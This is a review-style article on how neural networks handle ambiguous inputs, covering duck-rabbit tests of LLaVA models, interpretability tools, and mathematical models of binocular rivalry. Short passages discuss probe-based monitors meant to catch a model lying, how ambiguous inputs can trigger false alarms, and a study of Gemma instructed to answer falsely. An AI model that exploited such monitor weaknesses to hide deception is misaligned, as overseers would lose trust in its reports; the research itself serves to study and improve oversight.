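# Detecting competing internal interpretations in neural networks facing ambiguous inputs

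## Ambiguous inputs, rival readings and the tools for looking inside a network

Some inputs support two readings that cannot both be right. The best-known example is the duck-rabbit, a drawing in which the same two prongs can be seen as a duck's beak or a rabbit's ears. A sentence can be ambiguous in the same way if its words allow two grammatical parses, and so can a situation if the evidence fits two explanations. People and neural networks mostly respond to such inputs with a single reading, but researchers can inspect a network's internal calculations to look for the other.

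Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, gave the duck-rabbit to five models of the LLaVA family, open models that take a picture and a question and reply in text. The instruction was to list every animal in the image, so the models could name both. All five favoured words for the duck over words for the rabbit, and they tended to stop after one animal. Several different internal processes could produce the answer "duck". The network may never have computed anything that corresponds to a rabbit, or it may have done so early on and a later step cancelled the result. The rabbit reading may also have lasted until the final step and been narrowly outweighed, or it may still be present at the end in a form that doesn't affect the reply.

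### What people see

The duck-rabbit drawing first appeared in a German engraving of 1892, and the psychologist Joseph Jastrow made it famous. For *Do ambiguous images provide psychological insights?*, Wiseman and Watt (2025) asked 300 people online which animal they had seen first, and 213 chose the duck, 85 the rabbit and 2 neither. This preference can shift with the season. Wiseman and Watt cite a Swiss study in which people tended to see a rabbit around Easter and a duck in October.

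Psychologists call such a picture bistable because what a person sees can flip between two stable states while the image stays the same. The review *Top-down influences on ambiguous perception* (Scocchia, Valsecchi and Triesch, 2014) groups bistable pictures with binocular rivalry. In rivalry experiments, a stereoscope shows each eye a different image, such as left-leaning stripes to one eye and right-leaning stripes to the other. Viewers usually see one set of stripes for a couple of seconds and then the other, rather than a blend. The switches continue at irregular intervals for as long as they look, with occasional patchy mixtures in between. The image they see at a given moment is called dominant, and the other is called suppressed.

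People have only a little voluntary control over rivalry between stripes. In *Double dissociation of the effects of volitional control on perceptual selection*, Bressler, Noah and colleagues (2026) asked eleven people to keep left-leaning stripes in view for as much of each minute as they could. The stripes were dominant 54.5 percent of the time, against 49.3 percent when the same people just watched, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Voluntary control and the dynamics of perceptual bi-stability*, van Ee, van Dam and Brouwer (2005) ran a similar test on six people over many more sessions and found a significant increase, from 49.6 to 56.9 percent. The two results do not really conflict, because the gains are similar, at about five and seven points, and an effect this small takes a lot of data to detect.

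Attention and context influence how people see ambiguous figures more than they influence rivalry. Van Ee and colleagues also used the Necker cube, a wire-frame drawing that looks like a box seen from either above or below. When people tried to hold the view from below, its share of viewing time rose from 46 to 64 percent, but the other view still appeared more than a third of the time. Scocchia and colleagues report that people have more control over figures whose two readings differ in meaning, like the duck-rabbit, than over those that differ only in perspective, like the cube.

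Unlike rivalry, reversing an ambiguous figure usually depends on knowing that it is ambiguous. *Children struggle beyond preschool-age in a continuous version of the ambiguous figures task* summarises research showing that adults who do not know this rarely reverse the figure, and that only about half find the second reading once they are told there is one.

The line between ambiguous figures and binocular rivalry is not sharp, though. When Bressler and colleagues replaced the stripes with patterns whose halves can regroup across the two eyes into circles or straight lines, their subjects had strong control over what they saw. Ouhnana, Jennings and Kingdom (2017), in *Common contextual influences in ambiguous and rivalrous figures*, built a rivalry display that looks like a Necker cube. They found that observers who were strongly influenced by the surroundings in one task also tended to be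 influenced in the other, which suggests some shared mechanisms. The ambiguous figure is the closer comparison for a network, since the network gets one picture plus a prompt that supplies context. Rivalry is useful mainly for its well-developed mathematical models of how one reading suppresses another and then loses dominance.

### From a picture to a word

LLaVA's language model, like nearly all current ones, is a transformer. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position in two steps. The attention step adds information from other positions, and the feed-forward step (the "MLP") adds the result of transforming what the position already holds. Because layers add to the vector instead of replacing it,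 a running total connects the first layer to the last, which researchers call the residual stream. Later layers can use whatever an early layer adds unless a layer in between cancels it, so a discarded reading could in principle leave traces.

After the last layer the model compares the final vector with every entry in its vocabulary and gives each entry a score, called a logit. The logits *z* become probabilities by the formula

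p(word) = exp(z_word) / sum of exp(z) over the whole vocabulary.

The odds of "duck" against "rabbit" therefore depend only on the gap between their logits. A gap of 2 makes "duck" about 7 times as probable as "rabbit", and a gap of 5 about 150 times. If the software always picks the most probable word, a reader sees "duck" either way. The software then adds the chosen word to the input and runs the model again to produce the next one.

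A vision-language model adds an image encoder before the language model. LLaVA-1.5 uses the encoder CLIP, which divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 square patches and passes them through its own transformer to produce a vector for each patch. A projector, which is a small learned conversion, then changes these vectors to the size the language model uses, and the language model processes them in its sequence as if they were words. In the design that *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines, training adjusts only the projector and leaves the encoder and language model frozen, so the projector has to produce vectors that a text model can already handle.

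So the rabbit reading could be lost in the encoder, at the projector, or at any layer of the language model. The encoder also runs only once per picture, and its output stays fixed while the model generates its reply. The encoder has no equivalent of the seconds of continued viewing in which a person's perception flips.

### Six tools

Researchers have several ways of reading a network's activations, the numbers it computes during a run. One is a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from the activations at a given layer. A researcher could train a probe on unambiguous pictures of ducks and rabbits, then apply it to the duck-rabbit. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

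A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction that often corresponds to something recognisable. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP that uses 32 of its 65,536 features for each patch. This method can reveal properties that nobody thought to look for, but the approximation loses part of the signal, and researchers name each feature by guessing what it represents from the inputs that activate it.

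The logit lens is the quickest of the reading tools. It takes an activation from the middle of the network, treats it as the final one, and lists the words it favours. Takatsuki and colleagues applied it to the image patches of the duck-rabbit and found that some favoured "bird" and others "rabbit", so the rabbit reading was present, at least in that model. The lens cannot show whether those patches affect the answer. It can also miss information that the network stores in a form unlike its output vocabulary.

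To learn whether part of a network affects its output, a researcher has to change that part. In activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from one run into the same place in another, say from a plain rabbit picture into the duck-rabbit, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the activation at that place affects the answer, though the method does not reveal what the copied numbers mean. Ablation removes a component or a direction in activation space. If the answer changes, the output depended on what was removed. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information somewhere else.

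Steering adds a feature's direction to the activations at a strength the researcher chooses. It shows that adding this direction can change the output, but not that the network relies on the direction without steering. Steering too strongly also garbles the text, so Agate accepted a steered caption only if a standard measure of the wording's improbability rose by no more than a fifth.

### Information that is present and information that is used

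Probing a network and intervening on it can give very different results, even in very simple networks. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the latest opening bracket that is still unmatched. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 in the harder versions of the task, but removing the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy. When the researchers cut the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, while cutting a random link lowered it by about one point.

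Further interventions, on the quantities that determine where attention goes, showed that depth helps to compute the link. Whether information counts as "used" therefore depends partly on where one intervenes.

Conversely, the rabbit reading may influence the output even if a probe fails to find it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. In its middle layers, probes could recover little about the total from the patches that contain a shape. Yet copying one such patch from a picture with two shapes into a picture with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the last layers, probes read the total from the same kind of patch with more than 90 percent accuracy, but copying the patch had no effect on the answer.

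Both of those networks are small and specialised, but Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split in Gemma-2-9B, a general language model with nine billion parameters, which they had instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the 100 features that aligned best with a truth probe, and compared these with the 100 features to which the model's "True" or "False" answer was most sensitive. Only 12 features were on both lists. Ablating shared features flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that only the probe favoured flipped 6 percent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 percent. This is one probe at one layer of one model, so the 12 percent overlap may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that a probe can be accurate and still draw mostly on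 features that have little effect on the answer, so showing that the rabbit competes with the duck requires a stricter test than finding the rabbit with a probe.

### Two meanings of "superposition"

The word "superposition" often causes confusion in this literature. Interpretability researchers usually use it to mean that a network represents more features in its activations than the activations have dimensions. For example, CLIP's patch vectors have 1,024 dimensions, and Agate's dictionary has 64 times as many features. A 1,024-dimensional space can hold only 1,024 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold vastly more at nearly right angles. Features stored along these directions interfere with each other only slightly as long as few are active at once.

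Agate uses the same word differently, to mean that duck features and rabbit features are both active on the same picture. "Coexistence" is a clearer name for this. Packing happens all the time, even when the input is clear, and coexistence could happen in a network with a separate dimension for every feature.

Packing can, however, make two interpretations appear to coexist when only one is present. Suppose the duck and rabbit directions are not quite perpendicular and have a cosine similarity of 0.1. A duck feature with strength 10 then produces a value of 1 along the rabbit direction, even if no rabbit feature is active. A weak rabbit signal on the duck-rabbit image therefore means little without knowing how strong that signal is on an ordinary duck.

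### Hidden alternatives and false alarms

Readers who rely on a model's answer see only the interpretation it settled on. If the model calls the duck-rabbit picture a duck, the answer can look the same whether it never formed the rabbit reading or nearly chose it, so nothing prompts readers to check. An answer that names neither reading also doesn't show that the model lacks them. Agate found ten ambiguous pictures that LLaVA almost always described without naming either reading (it called a Necker cube "a wireframe drawing of a cube"). When the prompt offered the two readings and asked for one, the model gave a reading for all ten.

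Safety researchers hope to use probes to catch a model lying, by detecting content that is active in the network but missing from its answer. Ambiguous inputs can produce the same mismatch. If a model shown the duck-rabbit drawing answers "duck" while the rabbit reading is still active, a monitor that looks only for the mismatch will flag that answer just as it would flag a lie.

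## How models of binocular rivalry produce switching

The images in binocular rivalry stay the same, so the switches must come from a change inside the visual system. Most mathematical models of rivalry place that change in two groups of neurons that inhibit each other. The simplest of these models has only four equations.

### Two units that inhibit each other

Let unit 1 stand for the neurons that respond to left-leaning stripes and unit 2 for those that respond to right-leaning ones. Each unit has an activity *u* between 0 (silent) and 1 (fully active). It also has a level of adaptation *a*, a kind of fatigue that builds up while the neurons fire and fades while they rest. For unit 1 the equations are

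τ du₁/dt = −u₁ + H(I − βu₂ − ga₁)

τₐ da₁/dt = −a₁ + u₁

and unit 2 obeys the same pair with the subscripts 1 and 2 exchanged. The expression in brackets is the unit's net input. It consists of the strength *I* of the image, minus the inhibition from the other unit (β sets its strength), minus the unit's own adaptation (*g* sets how much that counts). H is a step function, equal to 1 if the net input is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. Activity changes quickly and adaptation slowly. In a close relative of this model, Murthy (2018), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of Binocular Rivalry*, uses time constants of 20 milliseconds for activity and 900 for adaptation.

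In an example with I = 1, β = 0.9, g = 0.5 and τₐ = 2 seconds, unit 1 has just become dominant. Unit 2 receives the full inhibition of 0.9 and is still adapted from its own recent dominance, so its net input is 1 − 0.9 − 0.5a₂. Unit 2 stays silent as long as a₂ is above 0.2, because its net input is then negative. Unit 1 receives no inhibition, and its net input can't fall below 0.5 however much it adapts, so it stays fully active.

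Meanwhile a₁ rises towards 1 and a₂ decays towards 0. When a₂ reaches 0.2, unit 2's net input reaches zero and the unit turns on. It inhibits unit 1, whose net input drops to 1 − 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.3, and unit 1 turns off. The cycle then repeats with the roles reversed.

How long does each turn last? Suppose that the units respond instantly, so that only adaptation takes time. Exactly one unit is then active at any moment, and adding the two adaptation equations gives

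τₐ d(a₁ + a₂)/dt = 1 − (a₁ + a₂).

The sum therefore settles at 1, which is why a₁ was 0.8 when a₂ reached 0.2. Write x = (I − β)/g for the adaptation level at which a suppressed unit breaks through. A unit that has just lost dominance starts at 1 − x, and its adaptation decays as (1 − x)e^(−t/τₐ). Setting this equal to x gives the length of one dominance period:

T = τₐ ln((1 − x)/x).

With the numbers above, x is 0.2 and T is 2 ln 4, or about 2.8 seconds. Making both images 5 percent stronger raises I to 1.05 and x to 0.3, which shortens each period by almost two fifths, to about 1.7 seconds.

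The formula works only if x lies between 0 and ½. With I = 0.8, unit 2's net input is −0.1 even when the unit is completely rested, so whichever unit becomes dominant first stays dominant permanently, an outcome modellers call winner-take-all. If I exceeds 1.4, the input from the images is greater than inhibition and full adaptation combined, and both units stay active. Rivalry occurs at intermediate values of I.

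The sharp step and the instant response are both simplifications. If the units took even a few milliseconds to respond, unit 2 would begin to adapt before it had silenced unit 1, and the takeover would stall. In *Dynamical Characteristics Common to Neuronal Competition Models*, Shpiro, Curtu and colleagues (2007) use a smooth S-shaped curve in their version of these equations. With this curve, a small rise in unit 2 slightly lowers unit 1, which weakens the inhibition on unit 2 and lets it rise further until the takeover is complete.

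### Levelt's four propositions

In the worked example, stronger images give way sooner, contrary to what one might expect. Willem Levelt described the same effect in people in 1965, as the last of four propositions about how rivalry depends on the strength of the images, which includes properties such as contrast, sharpness and the density of contours. In *The 'laws' of binocular rivalry*, Brascamp, Klink and Levelt (2015) checked the propositions against the accumulated experiments and substantially revised two of them.

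| | Original (1965) | Revised (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| I | Strengthening one image increases its share of viewing time. | Unchanged. |
| II | Strengthening one image shortens the other image's dominance periods and leaves its own alone. | Widening the difference in strength mainly lengthens the stronger image's periods. |
| III | Strengthening one image speeds up alternation. | Widening the difference slows alternation. |
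| IV | Strengthening both images equally speeds up alternation. | Generally true, but the effect may reverse for barely visible images. |

Proposition II was the surprising one, and nobody had tested it before Levelt. Ten observers viewed a white disc with the left eye and a black disc with the right, and held down a button for as long as they saw the black one. Blurring the white disc or lowering its contrast reduced the total time they saw it, because they now saw the black disc for longer each time. Each period of seeing the white disc lasted as long as before.

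In the two-unit model, too, a stronger image gains viewing time mainly by returning sooner. If the images differ in strength, each unit has its own breakthrough level, x₁ or x₂, and unit 1's periods last τₐ ln((1 − x₁)/x₂). Strengthening only the first image, from 1 to 1.05, shortens its own periods from 2.8 to 2.5 seconds and the other image's periods from 2.8 to 2.0 seconds.

Later experiments that varied both images independently found a different pattern. The stronger image's periods usually changed the most, and alternation was fastest when the two images were about equally strong. Brascamp and colleagues suggest that normalisation explains the difference. In this operation, which is common in the visual system, each signal is scaled by the total of the signals around it, so strengthening one image also weakens the other. In the two-unit model, this amounts to raising one input to 1.05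 and lowering the other to 0.95. The stronger image's periods then grow from 2.8 to 3.9 seconds, the weaker one's fall to 2.2, and a full cycle takes 6.1 seconds instead of 5.5. These changes match the revised second and third propositions. The explanation is still a conjecture, but it accounts for both patterns by adding only normalisation to the model.

Proposition IV also has a limit, which was first found in models. Shpiro and colleagues simulated four models that differ in their wiring and in how neurons tire. In all four, alternation speeds up with image strength only at the higher strengths. In Hugh Wilson's model, one of the four, this happens for inputs between 7.4 and 34. Between 4.2 and 7.4, one image stays dominant permanently. Between 2.2 and 4.2, the images alternate again, but stronger images slow the alternation. Below 2.2 and above 34, both neural populations are active together.

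The reversal at low strengths occurs because switching has a different cause there. In the worked example, the suppressed unit recovers until it overcomes the inhibition, which modellers call escape. In release, the dominant unit adapts so much that its activity collapses, and so does its inhibition of the other unit. A stronger image helps the suppressed unit escape, but it also sustains the dominant unit, which delays release. In *Mechanisms for Frequency Control in Neuronal Competition Models*, Curtu, Shpiro and colleagues showed mathematically that stronger input shortens dominance periods when escape causes the switches and lengthens them when release does.

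Human vision seems to work mostly by escape. Brascamp and colleagues infer this because proposition IV holds broadly, and because changing the contrast of the suppressed image shifts the timing of a switch more than changing the contrast of the dominant one. When they wrote, one study had looked specifically for the reversal, using patterns of moving dots. The reversal appeared when the experimenters varied how much of the pattern moved coherently, but not when they varied contrast. A likely reason is that the early visual system's response to contrast rises so steeply that even a faint image produces a fairly strong signal.

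The revised propositions also hold for some displays without a conflict between the eyes. One is a flat film of moving dots that looks like a rotating sphere and seems to reverse direction every so often. Observers tend to see the brighter set of dots in front, and reversals are most frequent when both sets are equally bright. So the mathematics of mutual inhibition may describe ambiguous pictures as well as rivalry, although a match in timing can't show that the same neurons are involved.

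### Random fluctuations and fatigue

The two-unit model switches at regular intervals, unlike people. One way to produce irregular switches is to replace adaptation with noise, meaning random fluctuations in the neurons' input.

With g set to zero and I to 0.8, the suppressed unit's net input is −0.1 while the other unit is active, so without noise the two would never switch. Shpiro and colleagues use fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.03. A fluctuation of 0.1 is rare at that level, but one eventually occurs, and the suppressed unit turns on and suppresses the other. A common picture is a ball in a landscape with two valleys. Random pushes mostly leave the ball near the bottom of one valley, but occasionally they carry it over the ridge into the other. In the same picture, adaptation slowly raises the floor of the valley that the ball is in.

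Noise and adaptation produce different distributions of dominance times. If noise alone carries the system over a fixed ridge, the chance of a switch doesn't depend on how long the current image has been dominant. Dominance times then follow an exponential distribution, in which very short periods are the most common and the standard deviation equals the mean. With adaptation alone, every period has the same length, so the standard deviation is zero.

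Levelt's observers fell in between. For nine of the ten, the standard deviation was about half the mean. Very short periods were rare, most were of middling length, and a long tail of slow ones skewed the distribution to the right. Levelt fitted the times with a gamma distribution,

f(t) = (λ/3!)(λt)³e^(−λt),

which describes the total wait for four random events that each take 1/λ on average. The mean is 4/λ and the standard deviation is 2/λ, which gives the ratio of one half. He guessed that the suppressed image produces bursts of excitation about 650 milliseconds apart and regains dominance at the fourth. Nobody has identified such bursts, but skewed distributions of this kind have turned up in most forms of bistable perception since.

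Kilpatrick (2013), in *Short term synaptic depression improves information transfer in perceptual multistability*, gives the usual interpretation. The scarcity of very short periods between switches points to a slow process that makes a switch unlikely just after the last one, and the wide spread of periods points to noise. In his own model, the slow process is synaptic depression, in which the connections between neurons weaken with use, rather than fatigue of the neurons themselves. *Multi-stable perception balances stability and sensitivity* tried to estimate the balance of competition, adaptation and noise by fitting a model with all three to data from different observers and displays. For 21 of 24 data sets, the fitted parameters fell in the same narrow range, a little way from the boundary where the model's behaviour changes qualitatively. In that range, the current percept is stable,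 but modest changes in the input can still affect it.

The balance between adaptation and noise may also depend on the stimulus. *Levelt's laws do not predict perception when luminance- and contrast-modulated stimuli compete* attributes rivalry between high-contrast stripes mostly to adaptation and rivalry between low-contrast stripes mostly to noise.

Still, the skewed shape is weaker evidence than it seems. The network in *Dynamical modeling of multi-scale variability in neuronal competition* has no random element, yet its interacting neurons produce irregular dominance times. "Noise" in these models can therefore mean either true randomness or activity too complicated to predict. Models with no fatigue can also produce gamma-like distributions, so researchers have looked for a better test in the order of long and short periods. According to *An alternating renewal process describes the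 buildup of perceptual segregation*, the lengths of successive periods in a competition model are weakly correlated when noise drives the switches and strongly correlated when adaptation does. In people, the correlations are modest but consistent.

### Evidence at one level, a decision at another

In *Binocular rivalry reveals an out-of-equilibrium neural dynamics suited for decision-making* (2021), Cao and colleagues used those correlations to argue for a different design. Their model has two levels and no neuronal fatigue, and it builds on *Bistable Perception Modeled as Competing Stochastic Integrations at Two Levels* (Gigante, Mattia and colleagues, 2009).

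The lower level has two "evidence" pools, one for each image. Each pool contains 25 elements that turn on and off at random, at rates that depend on the contrast of its image. The upper level has two "decision" pools of the same size. Elements within a decision pool excite one another, and the two pools inhibit each other, so almost all the elements in one are on while almost all in the other are off. The pool that is on determines what the person sees.

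The winning decision pool also sends inhibition down to the evidence pool that supports it, so evidence for the dominant image weakens while evidence for the suppressed image recovers. Once the evidence favors the suppressed image strongly enough, the other decision pool wins. It then inhibits its own evidence pool, and the cycle repeats.

The researchers measured rivalry at many combinations of contrast in the two eyes and fitted the model's 11 parameters to the results. The fitted model reproduced the revised propositions and the skewed distribution of dominance times. Many different parameter settings fitted almost equally well, and the researchers estimate that only three or four independent quantities in the model matter. The observations contain about 14, which is a good ratio for a model of this kind. The model also predicted that correlations between successive dominance periods grow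 with contrast. The human data showed the same pattern, and this is stronger evidence for the model because the pattern was not used in the fit.

An adaptation model did worse on the same test. A neuron that adapts during an unusually long period has not fully recovered when its image next becomes dominant, so a long period for one image should be followed by a short one for that image. Cao and colleagues fitted a standard adaptation-and-noise model to their data, and it predicted this negative correlation. But in their observers the correlation was positive, and both long and short periods tended to come in runs that spanned the two images. The two-level model produces these runs through slow drifts in the total evidence, because its decision pools switch more readily when there is more of it.

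This shows that fatigue isn't necessary for alternation, though a brain could have both mechanisms. In the two-unit model, a suppressed image has no activity, while in this one it is losing at the decision level but gaining at the evidence level.

### Neurons that follow the percept and neurons that do not

Recordings from monkeys fit a system with several levels better than a single pair of units. David Leopold and Nikos Logothetis trained monkeys to report which image they saw during rivalry and recorded from single neurons while they did so. Dayan's *An Hierarchical Model of Visual Rivalry* summarises the results. In the primary visual cortex, neurons that respond to only one eye fired for their image whether or not the monkey reported seeing it. Among neurons that receive input from both eyes, some fired more when the monkey reported their preferred image, and others did not change. In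 V4, a later visual area, more than half of the neurons did not change their firing when the reported image switched. Many of the neurons that did follow the percept kept firing at a reduced rate while their image was suppressed.

Six of 68 neurons in V4 fired more when their preferred image was *suppressed*, but none of 33 in the earlier areas did. Another eight in V4 and three in the earlier areas responded differently to the two images only during rivalry.

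The suppressed image is weakened, however. *Multistability and Perceptual Inference* (Gershman, Vul and Tenenbaum, 2012) cites brain-imaging studies that found weaker responses in the primary visual cortex during suppression, and experiments in which people were slower and less accurate at detecting a target shown to the suppressed eye. The monkey recordings and the imaging results differ somewhat on how early suppression begins, but both indicate that it is partial and that information about the unseen image reaches well into the visual system.

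Some models now show partial suppression too. In *A novel image-based neuronal network model framework for understanding visual multistability*, two pools of 2,000 simulated neurons compete, and the suppressed pool keeps firing a little, mostly around the time of a switch. Because neurons can fire for a suppressed image, a researcher has to compare the two pools, or record from neurons known to follow the percept, to tell which image is dominant.

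### Rivalry as inference

The models so far describe how a system alternates but not why a visual system should work this way. A second family of models starts from the purpose of vision, which is to infer what is in front of the eyes from incomplete evidence. In these models, each percept is a hypothesis about the cause of the input, and two hypotheses compete because they can't both explain the same patch of the world.

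Dayan built such a model from layers of units that represent patterns of increasing size. The bottom layer contains the pixels of two small grids, one for each eye. The layers above it represent half-bars, then whole bars, and the top layer has two units that stand for "horizontal bars" and "vertical bars". The connections specify how each higher pattern would produce the ones below it. Recognition runs this in reverse, adjusting all the units until they give the best available explanation of the pixels. When one eye gets horizontal bars and the other vertical bars, two explanations fit equally well. The network settles on one and stays there, so Dayan adds fatigue to the half-bar units to make it alternate.

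On this account, the competition is between explanations of the input rather than between the eyes. An experiment that swaps the images between the eyes several times a second supports this idea particularly well. People still see one image for a while and then the other, so their perception follows the image from eye to eye instead of flipping with every swap. The hierarchy also offers a reason why the activity of some neurons does not change with the percept. In Dayan's model, units that represent parts of the input without a rival stay active throughout, because both explanations depend on them. He suggests more tentatively that neurons that fire when their preferred image is suppressed may represent whatever the dominant explanation leaves unexplained.

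Unexplained input is central to predictive coding, a theory in which higher brain areas send predictions down to lower ones, which send back mostly the errors. Jakob Hohwy, Andreas Roepstorff and Karl Friston applied the theory to rivalry in 2008. If the brain predicts horizontal bars, the input from one eye matches the prediction and produces little error, while the vertical bars in the other eye keep producing a lot. The errors therefore favour the hypothesis that is currently losing. Cao and colleagues use the same logic to justify the inhibition that their decision pools send down to the evidence. They also argue that in a world that changes often, an observer who discounts evidence for the current belief will notice sooner when that belief is out of date.

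A third proposal needs neither fatigue nor accumulating errors. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a scene *s* given the images *x* is

P(s | x) ∝ P(x | s) P(s),

where P(s) is how plausible the scene was beforehand and P(x | s) is how well it predicts the images. The result is the posterior distribution. For realistic scenes it is far too large to calculate in full, and statisticians often approximate it by drawing samples, which are individual scenes picked at random in proportion to their probability. In the most common methods each sample is a small random change to the one before, so the sampler wanders around one likely scene for a while before it crosses over to another. Gershman and colleagues argue that vision works in this way and that people see the current sample.

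They tested the idea with a model of a small image, in which neighbouring points tend to belong to the same scene and either eye's signal may be unreliable at any point. No single scene can match both eyes when their signals conflict, so the sampler drifts between the two images. A full switch needs nearly every point to change, and each takes a random time to do so. The total time is therefore a sum of many random waits and follows a gamma-like distribution, even though the model doesn't include fatigue. Because neighbouring points are linked, the model also produces patchy mixtures of the two images, and switches that start in one place and spread, as people report.

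The match in timing is only approximate. The gamma distribution fitted to the simulated periods has a shape parameter of 1.44, compared with 4 in Levelt's data. Its standard deviation is therefore 83 percent of the mean instead of 50 percent, so the simulated timing is closer to pure noise than to the timing of Levelt's observers. Gershman and colleagues offer the model as a simplified explanation of dynamics that other models describe in detail, and it seems fair to judge it as one.

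Sampling also suggests how a system can represent uncertainty while showing only one reading at a time. If the evidence makes the duck 70 percent likely and the rabbit 30 percent, an observer with a graded belief would hold both readings at once, at strengths of 0.7 and 0.3, while a sampler would see only the duck about 70 percent of the time and only the rabbit the rest. *Perceptual multistability* (Safavi, Rolland and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the brain. On the sampling view, the brain need not store the whole distribution anywhere, because it exists only in the pattern of percepts over time, so a single snapshot of such a system would look completely certain.

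### Artificial networks that alternate

Several groups have built networks that alternate when they receive real images or solve real problems, which is a harder test than getting two units to take turns. *New insights into binocular rivalry from the reconstruction of evolving percepts* (Barkdoll, Lu and Barranca, 2023) describes a network in which the pixels of two different pictures drive two competing pools of spiking neurons. The neurons adapt, and the interaction of excitation and inhibition makes their firing irregular without added noise. The pools take turns dominating, for periods that are gamma-distributed and follow Levelt's propositions.

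The researchers then reconstructed the dominant image from the firing of the neurons. This worked even for photographs of natural scenes, although each pool had far fewer neurons than the image had pixels. The reconstructions were much worse for the first few hundred milliseconds, before either pool had become dominant. People often report seeing a blend of the two images during the same interval.

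Mostafa, Müller and Indiveri (2015), in *Rhythmic inhibition allows neural networks to search for maximally consistent states*, designed a network that alternates for another reason. The network has many small winner-take-all circuits, each of which selects one of several options. Connections between circuits encode which choices are compatible. A rhythmic inhibitory signal shuts down each circuit dozens of times a second, and the circuit selects again whenever the signal weakens. Only neighbours that are active at that moment can influence the selection. Because the circuits' rhythms differ slightly in frequency, the set of neighbours that can influence a circuit keeps changing.

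If some combination of choices satisfies every rule, the network searches until it finds that combination and then stops. The researchers showed this with a hard Sudoku puzzle, using one circuit per square. In all 100 trials, each from a different starting point, the network reached the unique solution and stayed there. If the rules contradict each other, the network can never settle, so it keeps moving among the possible combinations and spends more time in those that break fewer rules. The process is deterministic, but the share of time spent in each combination closely matches that of a random sampler.

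In this model, the network alternates between interpretations when its search for a consistent one fails. It learned from examples which inputs go together, and it switched when an input fitted none of those combinations. A clear input would have kept it in one state.

*Neuronal Adaptation for Sampling-Based Probabilistic Inference in Perceptual Bistability* (Reichert, Series and Storkey, 2011) combined sampling with fatigue. It used a deep Boltzmann machine, a network with several layers of on-off units and connections that run in both directions between neighbouring layers. Each unit turns on at random, with a probability that depends on the units connected to it, so the network draws samples from what it has learned. A sampler like this can get stuck near one interpretation for a very long time. Adding fatigue pushed it out, and the network switched between the two views of a Necker cube.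 Dayan had considered a random sampler for his model but did not see a reasonable way to add fatigue to it. In the Boltzmann machine, fatigue improves the sampling by helping the network explore alternatives it would otherwise miss.

### What switching needs

These models differ in nearly every detail, but removing parts of the two-unit model shows what they have in common. Without inhibition (β = 0), both units are active at once and neither image is suppressed. With inhibition but neither adaptation nor noise, the system settles into a steady state, usually with one unit dominant. Switching also requires recurrence, meaning that the network's current activity affects its later activity. Without recurrence, a constant input would give a constant output, and the suppressed unit could never recover.

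Of these ingredients, inhibition and recurrence are the hardest to replace. Models can replace adaptation with random noise, irregular firing, top-down inhibition of the evidence for the winning interpretation, or rhythms that drift in and out of step. Each of these keeps the network's state changing while the image stays the same, and each needs time to act. A network that processes its input once and then stops, as a transformer does for each word it produces, may suppress one of two interpretations, but it cannot keep alternating between them while the input lasts.

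## Tests that separate coexistence, graded belief, commitment and switching

A transformer that can't keep alternating between two readings may still treat them in several different ways. To tell these apart, we need to measure each reading separately. Let *a* be the strength of the duck reading at some layer and token position, and *b* the strength of the rabbit reading, as measured by a probe or a feature. It is convenient to scale *a* so that it averages 1 on plain pictures of ducks and 0 on plain pictures of rabbits, and to do the reverse for *b*. The faint rabbit signal that ordinary duck pictures produce then counts as zero.

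### Four hypotheses

Under early commitment, the network settles on one reading within its first few layers, and only that reading affects later computation. Under coexistence, both readings are active at the same layer and position, with strengths *a* and *b* that need not depend on how likely each reading is. Graded belief is the case of coexistence in which *a* equals the probability *p* of the duck and *b* equals 1 − *p*. Under switching, the dominant reading changes while the input stays the same.

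| Hypothesis | (*a*, *b*) within one run | As the picture slowly changes from rabbit to duck | Many near-identical pictures, *b* plotted against *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early commitment | (1, 0) or (0, 1) from an early layer on | *a* jumps from 0 to 1 at a tipping point, and *b* drops | Points at two corners |
| Coexistence | Both well above 0 together | Both stay high over a wide range | One cluster away from both axes |
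| Graded belief | (*p*, 1 − *p*) | *a* rises smoothly as *b* falls | Points along the line *a* + *b* = 1 |
| Switching | (1, 0) at one stage, (0, 1) at a later one | The duck dominates for more of the stages | Depends on the stage measured |

These are idealised values, and real measurements will be noisier. Different hypotheses can also hold in different parts of one network. For example, two readings might coexist in layer 10 but only one might survive to layer 25. Researchers therefore have to state which layers a claim about any of these hypotheses covers.

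Inputs with known odds are especially useful for telling commitment from graded belief. If the evidence favors one interpretation 55 to 45, a mutual-inhibition circuit without fatigue or noise would represent the two interpretations with strengths of 1 and 0, while a graded belief would give them strengths of 0.55 and 0.45.

### What can stand in for time

In a transformer, the possible substitutes for viewing time are its layers, the successive tokens it processes, and repeated samples of its answer.

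Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used layers. Among other tasks, they gave 18 language models questions such as the capital of Illinois, where Chicago is a tempting wrong answer and Springfield the right one. At every layer they applied the logit lens and computed

Δ = log p(Springfield) − log p(Chicago),

which is negative wherever the layer favours Chicago. Their "change of mind" score measures how far a model leaned towards the wrong answer before it moved back. If Δ falls to −2 and ends at +3, the score is 2. If Δ falls to −2 and ends at −1, the score is 1, and if it never goes below zero, the score is 0. They also recorded the layer from which Δ stays at zero or above.

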